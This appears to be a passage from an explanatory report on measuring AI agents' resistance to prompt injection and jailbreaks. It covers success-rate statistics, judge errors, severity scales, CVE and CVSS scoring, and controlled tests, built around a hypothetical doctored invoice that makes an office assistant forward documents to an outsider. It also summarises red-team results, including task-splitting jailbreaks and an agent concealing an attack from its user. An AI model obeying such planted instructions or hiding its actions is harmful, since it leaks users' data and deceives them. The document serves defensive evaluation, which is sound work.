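| Claude Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The formula's prediction is too high in every row, and rounding explains the error only in the last row, for Fable 5.1. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and the formula predicts about 1.0% from that rate. Even if the July rate for Opus 5 was really 0.15%, the formula would predict 2.2%.

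When some attacks work better than others, the success rate for a single try can be a poor guide to the success rate over repeated tries. Suppose an attacker has 100 doctored invoices, picks one at random and sends it 15 times. If every invoice has a 1% chance of working on each try, the attacker succeeds 14% of the time. Now suppose that one invoice always works and the other 99 never do. The success rate for a single try is still 1%, but the attacker now succeeds only 1% of the time, because resending an invoice that never works doesn't help.

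Sending 15 different invoices avoids this problem, but the targets may vary too. If the assistant at one office in 100 obeys every invoice and the others obey none, the attacker will fail at 99 offices however many invoices they send. Extra tries add less when the chance of success is already high, so averaging the results over easy and hard cases gives a lower figure than putting the average chance into the formula.

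The July figures for Opus 5 would fit a benchmark in which about 3% of cases are breakable, each with a 6% chance per try, and the rest are not. Many other patterns would fit equally well, but they imply very different success rates for a persistent attacker. If every case had an independent 0.2% chance of breaking on each try, an attacker would succeed 86% of the time within 1,000 tries. If only 3% of cases are breakable, the success rate never rises above 3%. A tester who has measured 15 tries therefore can't calculate the success rate after 1,000.

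Anthropic's July test of computer use is an extreme case of clustering, since all of the roughly 15 successes against Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the successes would have been spread over about nine scenarios. CAISI's agents show the same pattern. Their average attack success rate rose from 57% to only 80% over 25 tries, whereas independent tries would have raised it to practically 100%.

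A change of settings can alter how successes are spread across requests without altering the average success rate. When Chouldechova and colleagues made the Llama models' replies more random, the chance that a single reply was harmful stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. But some requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally, so the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries went up. A tester who reported only single tries would have seen almost no effect, and one who reported only the best of 49 might have concluded that randomness made each reply more dangerous.

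The formula can also greatly underestimate the chance of success, because a capable attacker learns from failure. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's prewritten emails succeeded 0.67% of the time, which predicts a 26% chance of at least one success in 45 independent attempts, the most their attacking model could make per scenario. That model rewrote the emails as it went and reached 96.7%. The only safe way to learn the success rate for a given attempt limit and kind of attacker is to measure it.

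Rates for the same *k* aren't comparable if the attacks have changed. On the September attacks, Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% and Opus 5 scored 4.8%, a nearly fivefold reduction. Comparing Fable 5.1's score with Opus 5's July score of 2.0% would suggest that the newer model had only halved the risk. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, and the products could hand some requests to an older model.

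### A judge that makes mistakes

A success rate also depends on the judge. For a test with one try per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

E(ASR) = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

E(ASR) is the attack success rate the tester will report on average, and *a* is the true rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge counts as successes.

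In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against both of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet the judge reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Calculation | Reported rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 76% | 16% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 46% |
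| System B | 90% | 30% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 60% |

A buyer would prefer system A, although the two are equally vulnerable. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent this, and neither does checking that the judge is equally accurate overall on both.

This can happen with real judges. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested on two Claude models from 2024. With a rule-based judge, its success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge determined which model looked safer.

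False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they now are for the best models. Suppose the true success rate is 0.2%, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 1% of failures. The expected reported rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 99.8%, or about 1.2%. That is six times the true rate, and roughly 85% of the reported successes are false positives. A judge that is right about 99% of the time can therefore put a system over a 1% threshold even when its true rate is well below it.

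A tester can correct for this by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system. Rearranging the formula gives

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which returns 50% for both systems in the example. At very low rates the correction needs an extremely precise estimate of the false positive rate, so it is usually better to use a judge that hardly ever raises a false alarm, such as a script that looks for the stolen copy in the sent mail. Some outcomes leave no such trace. To decide whether an agent had hidden an attack from its user, Gray Swan's competition relied on a model's score, which had to be above 7 out of 10, a threshold its organisers had not tuned on the competition's data.

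Attack success rates can mislead if the test requests are badly chosen, even when every response is judged correctly. The 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues used include one for tips on adult dating apps. They also reported that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly have violated it, seven were borderline, and two were fine. Several were only questions about whether the model *could* do something, and a model that answers such questions gets a high attack success rate even though it may have done nothing wrong.

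### No successes in 6,000 tries

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) discusses a public challenge that Fernando Irarrázaval ran on an assistant built with the OpenClaw software. Anyone could email the assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions never to follow emailed requests to reveal credentials, run commands or send data out. The 6,000 attempts led to $500 in model fees and the suspension of a Google account, but none obtained the secret.

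An attack that fails on every try may still have a success rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 6,000 tries, this probability is 5% when *p* is about 0.05%, and smaller for any higher rate. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is therefore about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives a quick approximation of this limit.

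The tries were probably not independent. If each person's emails would either all succeed or all fail, the 2,000 participants effectively made only 2,000 independent tries, and the limit rises to 0.15%. If the participants had only 100 different ideas between them, the limit rises to about 3%.

The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones people sent. It does not cover a specialist with a method none of them thought of, and 6,000 more emails from the same people would not show how often that specialist would succeed. Willison makes this point too. He thinks labs' training has made injection much harder, but he still advises against deploying a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. Anthropic's February tests support his caution, since an automated attacker with different goals broke the same model on 17.8% of first attempts in a graphical interface.

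The same arithmetic applies when a system card reports no successful attacks. With auto mode on, none of the 1,290 browser attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, which gives an upper limit of 0.23% per attempt. But those attempts were spread over 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, it is safer to count scenarios, and up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could be breakable.

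It also applies to the specified claim about the bookkeeper's assistant. With outside addresses blocked, the assistant sent no copies in 100 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which is above the tester's threshold of 1%. The tester would need 299 runs without a failure to get the upper limit below 1%. The statistics matter less than usual here because the block is ordinary code that an engineer can read. For a classifier or a retrained model, the runs may be the only evidence.

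A very small number of successes is nearly as uninformative as none. In September, Anthropic reported two successes in 2,800 computer-use attempts against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, and said the difference was indistinguishable from noise. If the two models were equally robust, seven successes would split at least that unevenly about 45% of the time.

### Who sets the threshold?

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted the July figures for Opus 5 in a blog post, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One of his readers disputed that prevention is impossible, but anyone who deploys a useful agent today has to accept some rate of failure, and somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable.

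A simple way to decide is to multiply the number of attacks a deployment will face by the success rate and the loss from each success. The table shows this calculation for three installations of an assistant that fails against 0.2% of attacks. The other figures are invented.

| What the assistant can do | Hostile emails a year | Loss per success | Expected successes a year | Expected loss a year |
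| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward lunch receipts | 50 | $100 | 0.1 | $10 |
| Pay any invoice | 5,000 | $20,000 | 10 | $200,000 |
| Pay invoices up to $200 without asking | 5,000 | $200 | 10 | $2,000 |

A success rate of 0.2% is tolerable for the office with the lunch receipts but far too high for the company whose assistant can pay any invoice. If that company is willing to lose $2,000 a year, its threshold is 2,000 / (5,000 × 20,000), or one success in 50,000. Showing that an assistant meets this threshold would take about 150,000 independent tries without a failure, and the result would apply only to attacks like those tested. Capping the payments is much easier, and makes the 0.2% rate acceptable without lowering it.

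The calculation does not account for attackers' preference for profitable targets, so a company that gives its assistant more power should expect more attacks as well as larger losses. An average is also a poor guide to a loss that would ruin the company or permanently expose medical records. In such cases, making the action impossible is better than looking for an acceptable success rate.

The same success rate can pose different risks to a vendor and to a single customer. Suppose an attacker sends one email to 1,000 inboxes, all with the same assistant, and the success rate is 0.2%. On average two assistants will obey, and if the runs are independent, the number will usually be close to two. But if a few emails work nearly everywhere and the rest work nowhere, most such attacks will fail completely and an occasional one will hit almost every customer. Each customer's risk is 0.2% either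 way, but the vendor has to prepare for a mass compromise only in the second case.

Some vendors publish thresholds for a different purpose. OpenAI pays outside researchers for reports of attacks that hijack its agents, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The doctored invoice, which worked in 12 of 100 runs, would not qualify. The threshold makes sense as a way to save staff time. An engineer who runs an attack with a 50% success rate five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once, whereas an attack with a 12% rate needs 24 runs for a 95% chance. But a failure rate below the bounty's threshold may still be far too high for a customer, since an attacker who sends the invoice to 100 companies might get documents from 12 of them.

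### Grading jailbreaks by severity

For jailbreaks, the success rate often matters less than what the attacker gets. Once a model has written a working exploit, the attacker can keep it, so it matters little that the model refused the previous 200 times. Developers have therefore started to set thresholds by severity.

One measure of severity is how widely a jailbreak works. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a top prize of $25,000 for a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. Both results have a 100% success rate if that means the share of questions answered, but the single prompt is more dangerous because it will probably work on other questions too.

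When Claude Fable 5 returned to the market after the export controls, Anthropic published an early draft of a more general scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic is developing it with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, partly so that companies and governments can describe a jailbreak in the same terms. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

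- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and tasks it works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, and may then raise it but not lower it.

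The scale has no separate score for how often a jailbreak works. An unreliable technique gets a lower score for capability gain if an expert has to pick out the useful answers. But an assessor can raise the final level for one sufficiently dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique rarely works.

The level also depends on the date. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, this would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, although the model does the same thing. Discoverability can change even faster. A technique scores zero on this measure while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and gets the full score once it is public. A severity grade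 is therefore hard to interpret without a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

The scale would not work for the bookkeeper's invoice because it measures what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. An injected instruction to forward a document gives the attacker no new expertise. The harm from an injection comes mostly from the victim's data and the permissions of the victim's assistant.

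In its September card, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. As an example of a critical jailbreak, it described one that is universal, easy to find, and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. Many serious jailbreaks would be less severe than that, so the statement is much weaker than saying that nobody had broken the safeguards.

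In one of the outside tests, the result depended heavily on the success criterion. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities, and reported 11 possible breaks. One was a request to find and patch a flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers split the task into harmless-looking pieces, such as fixes and worked examples, that Anthropic's policy also allows. Four of these ten sessions ended with an exploit, after a weaker model supplied the crucial parts.

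The testers succeeded four times if success means that an attacker with access to Fable 5.1 ends up with a working exploit, but never if Fable 5.1 must produce the exploit alone. Anthropic prefers the narrower criterion and expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, and a low severity grade would be fair. Testers could check this by giving a weaker model the same four tasks and the same amount of human help, without access to Fable 5.1.

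## How do software security and cryptography state the conditions of an attack?

Software security uses shared catalogues and scoring fields to settle many disputes over what counts as a successful attack. Cryptography uses definitions that fix the attacker's access and resources before anyone tries an attack. These definitions can express a failure that happens in 12 runs out of 100, which the catalogues and scoring fields can't record well. But the definitions usually come with proofs that nobody has for a language model.

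### What a CVE record has to contain

The CVE Program runs the catalogue of CVE numbers and authorises other organisations, many of them software vendors, to decide whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability and to publish its record. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also describe one as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows the violation of a security policy. The policy can be implicit, so a rule that the bookkeeper's assistant must not send invoices to strangers can count even if nobody wrote it down.

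Whether a failure counts as a vulnerability can depend on how it came about. An insecure default setting should normally count, but a well-documented change to the settings by an authorised user should not. The vendor probably has a vulnerability to fix if the assistant ships with permission to email anyone without asking, but probably not if the company's administrator turned off a confirmation step despite a clear warning in the manual. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count either, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. An attacker who gets a sentence past the mail classifier has not found a vulnerability in the classifier, although the theft that follows may reveal one in the assistant.

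A CVE record can be very short. It must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe the flaw in prose and link to a public reference. It should also include enough detail to distinguish the flaw from similar ones. No rule requires it to state the user's task, the attacker's knowledge or a success rate. This is reasonable for a catalogue mainly meant to name vulnerabilities. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists but not whether an organisation should fix it first.

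Some publishers include much more than the minimum. According to a November 2026 record for the task manager Vikunja, project members with write access could plant instructions in a project's title or tasks, and a coding agent would then load those instructions as authoritative at the start of a session. A deployer can tell from this who the attacker would be and what triggers the failure.

The Vikunja record also carries a label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw. In early December 2026, 32 records cited the CWE label *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. One concerns a library call in an IBM operating system and has no visible connection to language models, so the label is not a reliable way to count prompt injections. It may also miss some because, according to its guidance, a different label might suit indirect injection.

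### Scoring the invoice

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns some of an attack's conditions into fields with fixed values. An analyst fills in the fields, and a formula produces a score from 0 to 10. The table applies the definitions in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) to the specified claim about the bookkeeper's assistant. (FIRST is the non-profit organisation that maintains the system.)

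| Field | What it records | Value for the invoice attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network: the attacker only has to send an email |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker must actively get round security measures | Low: an untuned sentence got past the mail classifier |
| Attack requirements | Whether success depends on deployment or run-time conditions | Present: the invoice worked in only 12 of 100 runs |
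| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None |
| User interaction | Whether someone else has to take part | Passive: the bookkeeper asks for an ordinary summary |
| Confidentiality | How much information the attacker gets | Low: a copy of one invoice |
| Integrity, availability, effects on other systems | What else the attack damages | None |

With these values, the formula gives a low score of 2.3. Changing attack requirements to None raises the score to 5.3, which is medium.

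That field is the closest thing in CVSS to a success rate, and it has only two values. FIRST's example of a Present requirement is a race condition, which an attacker can exploit only by hitting the right moment, perhaps after several tries. The definition of attack complexity explicitly excludes the number of attempts. An assistant that forwards 12 invoices in 100 therefore gets the same score as one that forwards 1 in 10,000. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 50 such emails to the first assistant will almost certainly succeed at least once, but the flaw still gets a low rating from the formula.

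Under CVSS, analysts must also assume a more capable attacker than the one in the specified claim. The assumed attacker has advanced knowledge of the target, including its usual configuration and default defences, while the invoice attacker knew only which product the company used. This difference could matter a lot, since new attacks in CAISI's experiment raised the success rate against one model from 11% to 81%. A tester who tries only untuned sentences has not tested the system against the kind of attacker that analysts must assume.

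If an attack needs a particular configuration, the analyst has to assume the system is configured that way. The base score is therefore the same whether nearly every customer lets the assistant email strangers or hardly any do. Customers can correct for this with separate environmental fields. A company that has barred outside addresses could change confidentiality to None, which brings the score for this attack to zero. But it has to do this itself, because the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, supplies only base scores.

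Even professionals may read these fields differently. In November 2026 Amazon published a record for Kiro Web, its hosted coding environment. Crafted content could run commands in a customer's environment if the agent repeated the content to the user and was running on "specific models such as" DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5 or three others. Amazon set the attack requirements field to Present, and the vulnerability scored 7.5 (high). If Amazon chose that value because of the models, another analyst could object that the choice of model is a configuration, and that CVSS requires analysts to assume the vulnerable configuration is in place. The model names are probably more useful to a reader than the field, though "such as" leaves it unclear which other models are affected, if any.

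### Showing that a product is not affected

A supplier can also publish conditions under which a known flaw does no harm. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, lists five reasons for declaring a product "not affected":

- The product does not contain the faulty component.
- It contains the component but not the faulty code.
- It never runs the faulty code.
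- An attacker cannot control the faulty code.
- Built-in protections already prevent exploitation.

One of CISA's examples involves Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Applications that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers never ran the faulty code, so Heartbleed did not affect them.

This works well for an assistant's tools. A version of the assistant with no email tool is not affected by the invoice attack, whatever the model writes. A version whose system prompt tells the model never to email strangers may still be affected, because the tool is still connected. CISA warns suppliers not to assume that a program will follow a single path, because an attacker may be able to divert it, as planted instructions can divert a language model.

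Built-in protections qualify only if they completely prevent exploitation by known methods and neither attackers nor users can switch them off. A block on outside addresses would qualify if the vendor hard-coded it, but not if it were an optional setting, even though an office that left the setting on would be equally safe. A classifier that stops 99% of planted instructions would not qualify either, and VEX has no status for "affected, but rarely". CISA has since archived the document, but its distinctions are still a useful checklist for anyone claiming that an attack on a model does not reach a product.

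### Access, queries, time and advantage

Nearly any cipher fails against an attacker with enough time to try every key, so cryptographers include limits on the attacker in their claims of security. In a common form, a system is secure if every attacker with a stated kind of access, at most *q* queries and at most time *t* has an *advantage* of at most ε. The advantage is how much better the attacker does than a baseline such as blind guessing.

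Suppose a bank attaches a 32-bit code that depends on a secret to each payment order so that it can detect forgeries. Someone who guesses a code at random has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. If the bank's computer allows a million different guesses for one order, the chance rises to about 1 in 4,300. Because the chance of success depends on how many guesses are allowed, the cryptographic statement includes that number.

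Villa and colleagues extend this kind of definition to AI systems. They describe the attacker's access with a set of labels, which record whether the attacker can see the model, tamper with its training, inject text when it runs, or query it as a black box. A rule φ (phi) takes the user's prompt, the surrounding context and the system's result, and returns 1 if the result is acceptable. They then define a game:

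1. The system trains its model, and the attacker interferes if the labels allow it.
2. The attacker chooses the inputs that the labels allow.
3. The system produces a result.
4. The attacker wins if φ rejects the result, unless the win was trivial. Training a model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it about elephants would be a trivial win.

If the system gives acceptable results with probability at least *p* when nobody is attacking it, the attacker's advantage is

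Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − *p*).

The system is secure at level ε if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε.

The subtraction stops ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks. If the bookkeeper's assistant sends out 12% of doctored invoices but also 2% of clean ones, the attacker's advantage is 10 percentage points. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test of Llama 3.3 70B, the same subtraction gives emails with false claims of authority an advantage of only 4.2 points over nearly identical emails without them.

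The definition needs three changes to fit the invoice example. Villa and colleagues let the attacker choose the user's prompt, but someone who doctors an invoice cannot choose what the bookkeeper asks. They also limit the attacker to "polynomial time", which restricts how fast the work may grow as a problem gets larger. A product on sale has only one size, so a tester must set actual limits on queries and time instead. Finally, they acknowledge that no program can compute φ in general, but for one kind of theft, a script that checks the sent mail is a fair substitute.

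With those changes, a claim of security for the assistant might read as follows (the figures are invented):

> Version 3.1 of the assistant, on default settings, handles requests drawn from a fixed list of 50 office tasks. An attacker writes the text of one attachment and cannot see the model's weights. They may rehearse 1,000 times on their own copy of the assistant, spend 40 hours of work and $500 of computing, and then send one email. No such attacker can raise the chance that a copy leaves the company by more than 1 percentage point above the rate for clean invoices.

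The claim has separate budgets for rehearsals and emails because the company never sees the rehearsals. A limit on incoming mail would reduce only the email budget.

This claim covers every attacker within the limits, so testing cannot establish it. Cryptographers usually prove instead that anyone who broke the system could also solve some well-studied mathematical problem. Nobody has a comparable proof about how a language model will respond to an email.

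A claim of *vulnerability* is much easier to establish, because one successful attacker within the limits is enough to refute the security claim. The tester's 12 successes in 100 runs would refute the claim above, provided that clean invoices rarely leave the company. They would also refute it for any attacker with a larger budget, since an attacker doesn't have to use every rehearsal. Failed attacks are evidence only about attackers with the same resources or fewer. A deployer can therefore conclude from an amateur's success that a professional could also succeed, but should not conclude from an amateur's failure that a professional would fail.

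Calling a system vulnerable without stating the conditions of the attack leaves unclear which security claim is false. If the claim is that no attacker could ever succeed, whatever their resources, it is probably false for nearly every useful agent and for most ciphers.

Villa and colleagues also prove a theorem about systems in which one component proposes a result and another accepts or rejects it. If each component is secure for its own part of the rule, the combination is secure for both parts together. The theorem would suit an assistant with a separate filter on its actions, but only if someone can first establish that the filter is secure. A filter that is itself a language model needs the same kind of evidence as the assistant.

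### Can a model have a vulnerability of its own?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE number for a model nearly always describes the wrong thing. A model's weights are a file of numbers, which does nothing until other software loads it and acts on its output. NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a CVE number would help users fix it, instead of restating an attack that works on all models. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. Its one exception is a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger causes bad behaviour, because users can then identify the affected file and replace it.

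Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* set a different threshold in 2023 for what counts as a vulnerability. The ability to inject part of a prompt counts only if the injected text substantially changes the model's behaviour, for example by making it perform a completely different task. Microsoft treated manipulated responses as out of scope if only the attacker sees them, and gave higher severity to those that affect other users. The doctored invoice would count under this rule, but a user tricking a chatbot into swearing at them would not. An instruction to report a false total is harder to classify, because the assistant is still writing the summary that the user asked for.

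The CVE Program has moved in a similar direction. Its AI working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models themselves, and drafted a playbook on when to assign CVE numbers. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security vendor Zafran, the group's early view was that injections that only bypass detection should generally not get a number, while those that expose personal data or cause another classic weakness can get one. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its own CVE policy and generally does not reserve numbers for flaws on its servers. The lack of a CVE record is therefore weak evidence that a hosted assistant is safe.

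Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* objects that the existing system was designed around traditional threats. The current CVE rules also prevent publishers from refusing to assign a CVE number solely because the technology is AI.

NVIDIA supports its case with a comparison to SQL injection, where the fault lies with the application that passes on a hostile query, not with the database. But application developers have no equivalent of parameterised queries for language models, which weakens the comparison. Some models also resist planted instructions far better than others, and the CWE entry lists training as one possible source of the weakness. The Kiro record suggests that the answer to NVIDIA's second question is sometimes yes, since the attack depended on which model the agent was running.

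Even so, Amazon fixed the Kiro flaw in Kiro. This is the best argument for NVIDIA's position, because people use CVE numbers mainly to learn what to patch. The CVE rules contain a test that fits the problem quite well. When a product is vulnerable because it relies on another product's functionality, the publisher asks whether there is a secure way to use that functionality. If there is, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number. Otherwise, a single number covers the shared functionality. An office assistant can use a model securely against invoice theft by blocking outside addresses, so the number belongs to the assistant. For false totals in a summary, there may be no secure way to use any current model on untrusted text. A single number for that flaw would then cover practically every model, and a buyer would learn almost nothing from it.

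NVIDIA is therefore mostly right about where CVE numbers should go, but that conclusion applies only to a catalogue of things to patch. Models can still have security properties worth measuring. A buyer choosing between two models needs to know which one more often follows instructions from untrusted sources, and can compare their attack success rates under stated conditions without a CVE number.

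### Conditions an attacker can bring about

A report can state every condition of an attack and be fully reproducible, yet describe no real weakness. Suppose a tester reports that the bookkeeper's assistant forwards invoices in 100 out of 100 runs if the attacker has first edited its system prompt. The report is accurate, but an attacker who can edit the system prompt has already broken into the company's systems, and the assistant is following its instructions.

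Maintainers of ordinary software now receive many such reports from people who use AI to look for flaws. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* (2026), the developer defnull describes several. One warned that attackers could run code on a server if they first obtained the secret key the server uses to sign its cookies. Another claimed that an internal function could crash a program, but the demonstration called the function directly, bypassing its usual safeguards. Defnull asks for a demonstration of the whole attack under realistic circumstances, or at least an explanation of how each precondition could arise by accident or through an attacker's efforts.

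Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, gives its staff similar advice. According to its *Shepherding AI Reports*, AI systems invent sequences of steps that seem to reach a flaw but cannot happen in practice. Staff should never accept an AI-written claim that attackers can reach a flaw unless the report includes a working demonstration or a trace from a tool that detects memory errors. They should also be suspicious of demonstrations that call functions an attacker normally cannot call.

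Testers of AI systems can easily make the same mistake by pasting a planted instruction straight into a model's input, which is much like calling an internal function directly. In the real product, the mail server might strip hidden text, the classifier might quarantine the message, or the assistant might read only the first page of the attachment. To show that an outsider can reach the model, the tester has to send an email from an outside account.

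The attacker does not have to cause every condition personally. The bookkeeper asks for summaries of invoices every day, so an attacker can simply wait for one. Default settings hold without anyone's help. The conditions that need defending are the ones that neither the attacker nor ordinary use would bring about:

| Condition in a report | How it could come to hold | Does it need further support? |
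| --- | --- | --- |
| The invoice contains a planted sentence | The attacker writes it | No |
| The user asks for a summary | Ordinary use | No |
| The user asks about one particular customer | Ordinary use, but perhaps rarely | An estimate of how often |
| Confirmation is off, although it is on by default | An administrator changes it | Evidence that real customers do this |
| The attacker can edit the system prompt | An earlier break-in | A reason why the assistant makes the break-in worse |

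The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* turns some of this into rules for AI companies that find vulnerabilities in bulk. During the six-month trial, participants must provide reproducible evidence and have a human validate each finding. They must not assign a CVE number if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful real-world relevance. The pilot recommends, but does not require, that they record the relevant configurations, login requirements and assumptions about exposure. It also suggests asking whether a vulnerable environment is "guaranteed or even likely".

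Applied strictly, these tests could exclude real attacks, because attackers combine flaws. At the CVE Program's July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys stressed that a weakness may matter much more when combined with others. Defnull makes an exception for bugs that greatly increase the damage from another common bug, although a public bug report is usually enough for those.

One way to handle such cases is to subtract what the attacker could already do, as CVSS does when it counts only an *increase* in access or some other new harm. Suppose an attack on the assistant works only from a colleague's email account. If the attacker gets only a copy of an invoice already in that colleague's inbox, the assistant has added nothing to the harm of the stolen account. But if the assistant pays invoices when asked by internal email, the attacker can also get payments from the company.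 The report should then state the stolen account as a condition and count only the payments as the harm.

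## How can an evaluator find out which conditions matter?

Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant to pay an invoice, and the assistant also sends a copy to an outside address. A tester finds a planted sentence in the invoice. The tester also knows many other details of that moment, such as the notes in the assistant's memory, the model version, the other emails in the inbox and the day of the week. Some of these details mattered, though most probably did not.

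The tester can get from this one failure to a supported statement of its conditions in six steps:

1. Run the same task with a clean invoice.
2. Repeat the original case, unchanged, to find out how often it fails.
3. Change one element at a time.
4. Test combinations of the elements that seem to matter.
5. Try the attack on tasks, models and versions that played no part in the earlier steps.
6. Remove everything the failure can do without.

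### Clean invoices and plain orders

If the assistant also sends out clean invoices, the planted sentence may have nothing to do with the failure. The tester should also ask the assistant directly to send a copy to that address. An assistant that can't do this for its user can't do it for an attacker either, and its failure will look like resistance. AgentDojo includes such a check. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used AgentDojo to attack two small open models and found that Gemma3-4B resisted more injections than Qwen3-4B but also completed fewer ordinary tasks. They suspect that Gemma3-4B resisted some of the injections only because it was unable to carry them out.

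Another useful control is a plain order that states the attacker's goal. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, Hofer and colleagues' best attacks tuned to a single task hijacked Qwen3-4B about 67% of the time. The plain order worked about 25% of the time, so more than a third of that success rate could be achieved without clever wording. In the office setting, the plain order almost never worked.

The tester then has to repeat the original case more than a handful of times. Hofer and colleagues ran each finished attack six times, which is reasonable for an average over many attacks. But a single attack that works 24% of the time has a 19% chance of failing all six runs. Removing the randomness from the model's choice of words may not remove the need for repeated runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model can assign slightly different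 probabilities to words when given identical requests, because servers process requests in batches with other customers' and on different hardware.

### One change at a time

Changing only one element of a test is hard, because details such as tool names can also affect the result. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) renamed tools in three sets of agent tests without changing the attacker's goal or the scoring. In one set, Agent Security Bench, replacing names like "DNSPoisoning" with harmless ones like "DNSConfiguration" raised the attack success rate by 11.67 percentage points on GPT-5 mini and 13.21 on Claude Haiku 4.5. In another set, MCPTox, they replaced harmless names with threatening ones, and the rate on GPT-5 mini fell by 11.00 points.

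Most of the effect on that model occurred without a threatening name to warn it. Karamchandani and colleagues also tried new harmless names that matched the threatening ones in length, number of tokens and capitalisation, and these produced 8.54 points of the 11.00-point fall. On AgentDojo, renaming a tool changed the rate by only half a point, which is well within sampling error.

A tester should pair each change with a harmless change of about the same size, as a drug trial uses a placebo. For example, to find out whether the word "urgent" in the planted sentence matters, the tester could replace it with "attached" in one set of runs and delete it in another.

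### Memory and payment

Suppose the tester suspects two conditions, the stored memory and the request to pay. The tester runs the doctored invoice 100 times in each of the four combinations, restoring the same notes from one earlier session before every run with memory on. These results are invented:

| | User asks for a summary | User asks to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory off | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
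| Memory on | 1 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

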